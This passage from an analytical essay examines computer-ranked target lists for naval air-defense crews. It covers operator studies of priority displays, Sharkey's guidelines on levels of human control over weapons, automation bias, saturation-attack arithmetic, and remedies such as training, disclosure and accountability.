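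The eight seconds also leave out the time needed to check the options. At one minute each, checking all ten would take a crew ten minutes. At two minutes each it would take 20, longer than the unaided crews needed to come up with their three. The article doesn't mention a ranking, which could let a crew stop at the first option that worked. In a later experiment, DASH-3, US, Canadian and British operators tested tools that generate whole courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*.

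Aegis ships had a priority list when Rummel interviewed officers in the 1990s. Recent announcements don't show what has become of it, because the functions they describe don't require ranking. Eckstein reported in *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’* (2023) that the Navy was developing decision aids for its planned Integrated Combat System. Eckstein also reported in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) that destroyers in the Red Sea had received new software. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) describes AI that helps Aegis detect and track objects and tell real threats from false alarms. Peck reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) that the Pentagon was also looking for AI to identify missile and space threats.

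### Four priority lists for radar operators

The clearest recent description of a ranked list is in *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces* (Hallenberg and Palmgren, 2025), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Hallenberg and Palmgren worked with the defense company Saab on displays for radar operators. The operators' existing systems let them sort a list of targets by various properties but didn't rank the targets by importance. Hallenberg and Palmgren designed four lists that ranked them.

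| Design | How it showed priority | What operators thought |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Highest priority at the top | Right order, but hard to follow when rows moved |
| Size | Larger entries for priority targets | Clear, but covered more of the map |
| Opacity | Fainter entries for other targets | Confusing, because faint entries looked inactive |
| Bar | A bar that filled as priority rose | Useful, but didn't show when a target became important |

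Four experienced operators tried interactive prototypes and discussed them in interviews. Three saw potential in a computed priority list. All four wanted the highest priority at the top, regardless of the rest of the design.

The operators' main complaint about the sorted list was that when rows simply moved, they couldn't tell what had happened. They suggested adding a sound, along with arrows and numbers to show how far each target had moved, as on a sports scoreboard. They also wanted a selected target to stay selected when the order changed, which would prevent some of the mistakes that moving rows can cause. Finally, they wanted to see each target's absolute importance, because a moderately urgent target looks critical if it is first in the list.

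These are opinions about a design. Hallenberg and Palmgren didn't measure how quickly or accurately the operators worked with the lists, or whether they checked the top target. The prototypes had no working AI behind them, and the operators had to assume that the priorities were correct. They still kept asking about the reasons for the priorities, and wanted to be able to override the AI or turn it off.

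The operators also listed the factors they consider when they identify a target. Most had appeared in the US Navy studies, but the operators added the type of mission and their own area of responsibility. An algorithm that used only radar data could not take these two factors into account.

A separate test measured performance under different workloads, using a map filter instead of a list. Five experienced operators and a human factors engineer watched a map with 150 symbols. Every ten seconds, black rings appeared around five symbols, and participants had to click on as many of these targets as they could. In half of the one-minute rounds, the filter enlarged three of the targets and faded every other symbol, including the other two targets. In some rounds, participants also had to listen to letters and report when one matched the letter one or two places earlier, which added to their workload.

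Under the heaviest workload, four participants did better with the filter, one did better without it, and one did equally well either way. A split of four to one could easily be chance (p = .375 on a sign test). The results for individual targets are more informative. Participants almost never missed the enlarged targets, and missed none while also doing the letter task. But they had more trouble finding the faded ringed targets than ringed targets on the ordinary map. A filter like this could therefore make an attacker harder to spot if the computer mistakenly gave it a low priority.

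Participants' sense of control also depended on how busy they were. When there was no letter task, all six felt at least as much in control without the filter as with it. Under the heaviest workload, sense of control was higher with the filter.

### The guideline against ranked target lists

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control addressed ranked lists in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, written by its chair (Sharkey, 2018) for governments discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention. The paper divides human control into five levels, which don't match the ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

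| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting an attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The computer lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person can be shown to deliberate |
| 3 | The computer selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The computer selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
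| 5 | The computer selects a target and attacks | Unacceptable |

A ranked list belongs at level 2, but Sharkey calls such a list "particularly problematic" because automation bias could lead people to accept the top target unless they have enough time and attention to think it over.

The argument draws on Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. When people think automatically, they tend to accept suggestions, suppress doubt and ignore missing information. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until someone notices that he is shooting at a wolf. Deliberate thinking can correct such mistakes, but stress or pressure for a quick decision easily disrupts it.

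The evidence for the warning is weaker than the argument for it. The sentence about ranked lists has no footnote of its own. Sharkey cites a 1996 chapter by Mosier and Skitka on automation bias in general, and refers readers to a longer chapter, Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, for the levels of control. Sharkey mentions the Tomahawk experiment only under level 3, as evidence against having a person approve a single target. The source given is Cummings's 2006 article on accountability, which only cites the 2004 conference paper that reports the experiment. Sharkey also repeats the 2006 article's mistake of dating two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft to 2004 instead of 2003.

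The experiment fits level 2 better than level 3, because participants chose among several graded missiles. Its results are therefore more relevant to the sentence about ranked lists than to the one that cites them. Sharkey calls the participants operators, but they were students choosing weapons, not targets. The guidelines also present the experiment as a case of people disregarding contrary information or not looking for it, but it measured neither behavior.

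These problems don't undermine Sharkey's claim about ranked lists, which is only that automation bias "could" lead people to accept the top target. The study of fingerprint examiners, which the guidelines don't cite, supports that claim better than any study they do cite. The flat rejection of level 3 is harder to defend on the evidence. In the ground-combat experiment by Rovira and colleagues, a single recommendation helped more than a ranked list when it was right, and both did serious harm when wrong. Legal or moral reasons may still favor having a person choose the target instead of approving one, but those don't depend on the experiments.

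Time and attention may also not be enough to catch wrong advice. Many of the students who followed wrong advice in the life-support experiments had opened every reading they needed to check it, but still missed the contradiction.

### When a crew can't deliberate

Sharkey's guidelines are about deciding whether an attack is lawful, including whether it is necessary and whom else it might harm. Such deliberation makes sense when a commander can postpone a strike. In a saturation attack, where the enemy sends more missiles and drones than the defenders can handle at once, the crew must decide before the weapons arrive. Removing the ranking from the screen doesn't give the crew any more time, and the crew then has to use some of its limited time to decide where to look.

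Suppose an officer has time to check 20 of 40 tracks, and eight of the 40 are attackers. Checking them in an arbitrary order, such as by track number, the officer will reach four attackers on average. If a ranked list puts seven of the eight in its top half, the officer will reach seven, even if the first track on the list is an airliner. For deciding where to look, a ranking beats an arbitrary order whenever it puts more than half of the attackers in the top half, which is much easier than getting the top item right.

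This comparison is somewhat unfair to crews, who don't check tracks in an arbitrary order. An officer who started with the nearest and fastest tracks might reach six of the eight attackers, only one fewer than the computer.

An officer who works down the ranked list will never reach the eighth attacker, which had an even chance of being checked when the order was arbitrary. An enemy who learned what the algorithm looks for could try to get more missiles ranked that low. The officer could guard against this by checking the top 16 tracks and four picked at random from the other 24. That would give a low-ranked attacker a one-in-six chance of being noticed, but the officer might miss attackers ranked 17th to 20th.

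In another paper for the same arms-control committee, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose allowing for such differences by making the legally required level of control depend on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it performs its task. They use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels. Under rules like these, defending a ship against missiles on the open sea might require less deliberation for each target than planning a strike on a city.

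The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, which ICRC (2026) defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A ranked list from which an officer chooses falls outside that definition, though a system that fired at the top track by itself would meet it. This leaves a gap, because an officer's approval counts as human intervention even if the officer always approves the top track and so adds very little to the decision.

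### Training, disclosure and accountability

Policy analysts mostly propose remedies that leave the ranking in place. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends consistent design, regular reviews of the policies for using a system, and qualification standards to make sure users understand it. Its military example compares the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, and concludes that the Army's practices favored trusting the system, that the Navy's favored trusting people, and that people were harmed under both.

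The comparison shows that organizations can use similar technology very differently. It can't show how much the policies contributed to the accidents, because Patriot and Aegis also differ in equipment and mission. According to Cummings, the Patriot operators had confusing displays, too little training and only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, any of which could have contributed.

The evidence on training is mixed. Cummings wrote that training could address automation bias, but noted conflicting results from Skitka and colleagues. The content of training may matter, since seeing the aid fail early helped the students in the life-support experiment.

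Telling users about a system's limits is cheaper than training them, but they may ignore the information. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 to add more prominent warnings to its driver-assistance software. Drivers didn't have to read the written summary that came with the update, and the update's effect on safety was still unclear a few months later. In *Future Tech*, from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), John Babick argues that when AI marks a ship's equipment fault as high priority, the crew should see the reason and how confident the model is. His example is about maintenance, where the crew usually has time to read the explanation.

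Few of these remedies have had a direct test on a ranked list.

| Remedy | Closest test | Did it use a ranked list? |
|---|---|---|
| Let users see the aid fail | Life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues | No, a single diagnosis |
| Tell users how reliable the aid is | Email experiment by Markus and colleagues | Yes, but with no comparison group that didn't know the reliability |
| Show the reasons | Vehicle-planning experiment by Mercado and colleagues | Yes, with two options |
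| Make users justify their decisions | Flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | No |
| Change the organization's policies | Case studies of Patriot and Aegis | No |

Accountability is a less obvious remedy. Cummings worried that a weapon display could become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. An officer who fired at the wrong aircraft might feel that the computer had made the choice by ranking that aircraft first. The evidence is indirect. In interviews cited in the article, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors, but none of them was using a weapon.

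There is better evidence that accountability reduces errors. Cummings describes a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants in a flight simulation had to justify their strategies and results. They made fewer commission errors, missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to report, and performed better overall. Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people in groups tend to feel less responsible. This is a reason not to simply add a second officer to approve the top track, although a second officer might notice something the first missed. Naval officers already have to answer for what they shoot at, so also requiring them to justify their decisions might change their behavior less than it changed the participants' behavior.
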